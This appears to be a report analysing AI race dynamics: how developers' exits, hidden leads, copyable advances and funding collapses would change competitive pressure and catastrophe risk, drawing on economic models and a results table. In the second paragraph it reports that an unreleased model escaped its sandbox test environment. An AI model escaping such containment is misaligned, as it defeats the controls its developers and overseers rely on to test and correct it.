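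Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which firms see each other's models only after a delay, so a firm can stop holding back and build a lead before its rival responds. Under their formula, with the values from one of their examples and a constant disaster rate of 0.8, restraint breaks down once a firm can secretly build a lead that would raise its profits by about 42%. Restraint can last through any delay if the risk is high enough, but it fails even with a very short delay when the risk is too low.

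Whether an AI developer can restart depends on what it gives up when it stops. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI kept the means to resume. Inflection and Adept lost most of their staff, so their decisions were closer to the permanent stop in *Racing to Ruin*. A developer that expects to lose its team and most of its customers will wait longer to stop than one that can return easily.

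### How exits could affect safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when more firms are racing, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and less into safety. If so, a firm's exit should make the race safer. The table gives Gan's results for different numbers of equally advanced labs, and for a rule that sets one pace for all of them.

| Labs | Share of computing power used to advance capability | Length of the final race | Chance of catastrophe |
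|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The direction of these results is more informative than the numbers. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the strength of competition to match them. Gan also assumed that when one lab leaves, the others keep the same computing power and staff. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired people from the companies that retreated, which may have sped them up.

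A trailing developer can put pressure on the leader without being close behind. By Gan's formula, a lab with a one-year lead over two equal rivals would gain only about a sixth less from an extra month's lead than if all three were level. With a two-year lead, it would gain about half as much as if they were level. A distant follower's exit would matter less than a close one's, but it could still reduce the pressure on the leader to hurry.

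### A visible advance that others can copy

If a leader released a much better model that others could reproduce within months, as they did with o1, the first to stop frontier training would be startups that sell access to general-purpose models and soon need more money. Customers would have less reason to pay for a second-best model, and the startups could build products on another company's model instead. Google, Meta and the best-funded independent developers would continue, because they could catch up fairly cheaply and would quickly lose customers if they didn't. Some companies that had stopped training might return with smaller models.

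Competitive pressure on safety would probably stay high because several developers would remain close together. In theory, more complete sharing could remove that pressure. Gan shows that if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would account for the full risk its research added. Labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. But even a few months' delay gives the leader a head start worth racing for, and companies can keep some research private.

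### A lasting secret lead

Suppose one developer gets far ahead and keeps its best models private. At first, no rival would quit because of the lead, since none would know about it. Trailing developers would progress more slowly because they couldn't copy the leader's models. They also couldn't change direction in response to the lead. In Kim and Poggi's model, a firm that sees its rival discover a faster method may go back to the older method and try to finish first, but it can't do this if the discovery is secret.

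Developers that quit would do so when the leader revealed a product they could not match. Startups would stop frontier training, and so would companies willing to license the leader's model, as Apple did with Google's. Meta or a government-backed developer might spend more instead, especially if it could learn how the leader's model worked.

Until then, the leader would have time to slow down for safety. But it might not know this, because its rivals could be hiding strong models too. If every rival quit and the leader knew it, Gan's formula would give the same slow pace as the common rule, since there would be nobody left to beat. That pace best protects the labs' own future profits, but it doesn't account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A foreign competitor could also push the leader to keep moving fast.

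### A collapse in funding

If investors withdrew, whether a developer stopped frontier training would depend on how much money it had, not how far behind it was. Startups with little cash would stop first. OpenAI and Anthropic could follow if they still depended on outside funding, even if they had the best models. Google and Meta could fund training with profits from their other businesses, so a trailing developer might outlast the leader. Many companies would probably finish training runs that were nearly complete and cancel the next ones. Similarly, in drug development, market falls had a clear effect only on early projects.

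Competitive pressure should fall when fewer developers remain at the frontier, as it does in Gan's model when three labs become two. The remaining developers might offset some of this drop by hiring staff and buying computing power from those that left. They could also have less to spend on safety. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make firms safer when there are few competitors, because the firms can spend more on both safety and speed. A collapse that left a few poorer firms could therefore slow the race but make each firm less careful.

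The survivors would also still have to compete with open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that if every developer of closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41% of its market share to open-weight models in a year.
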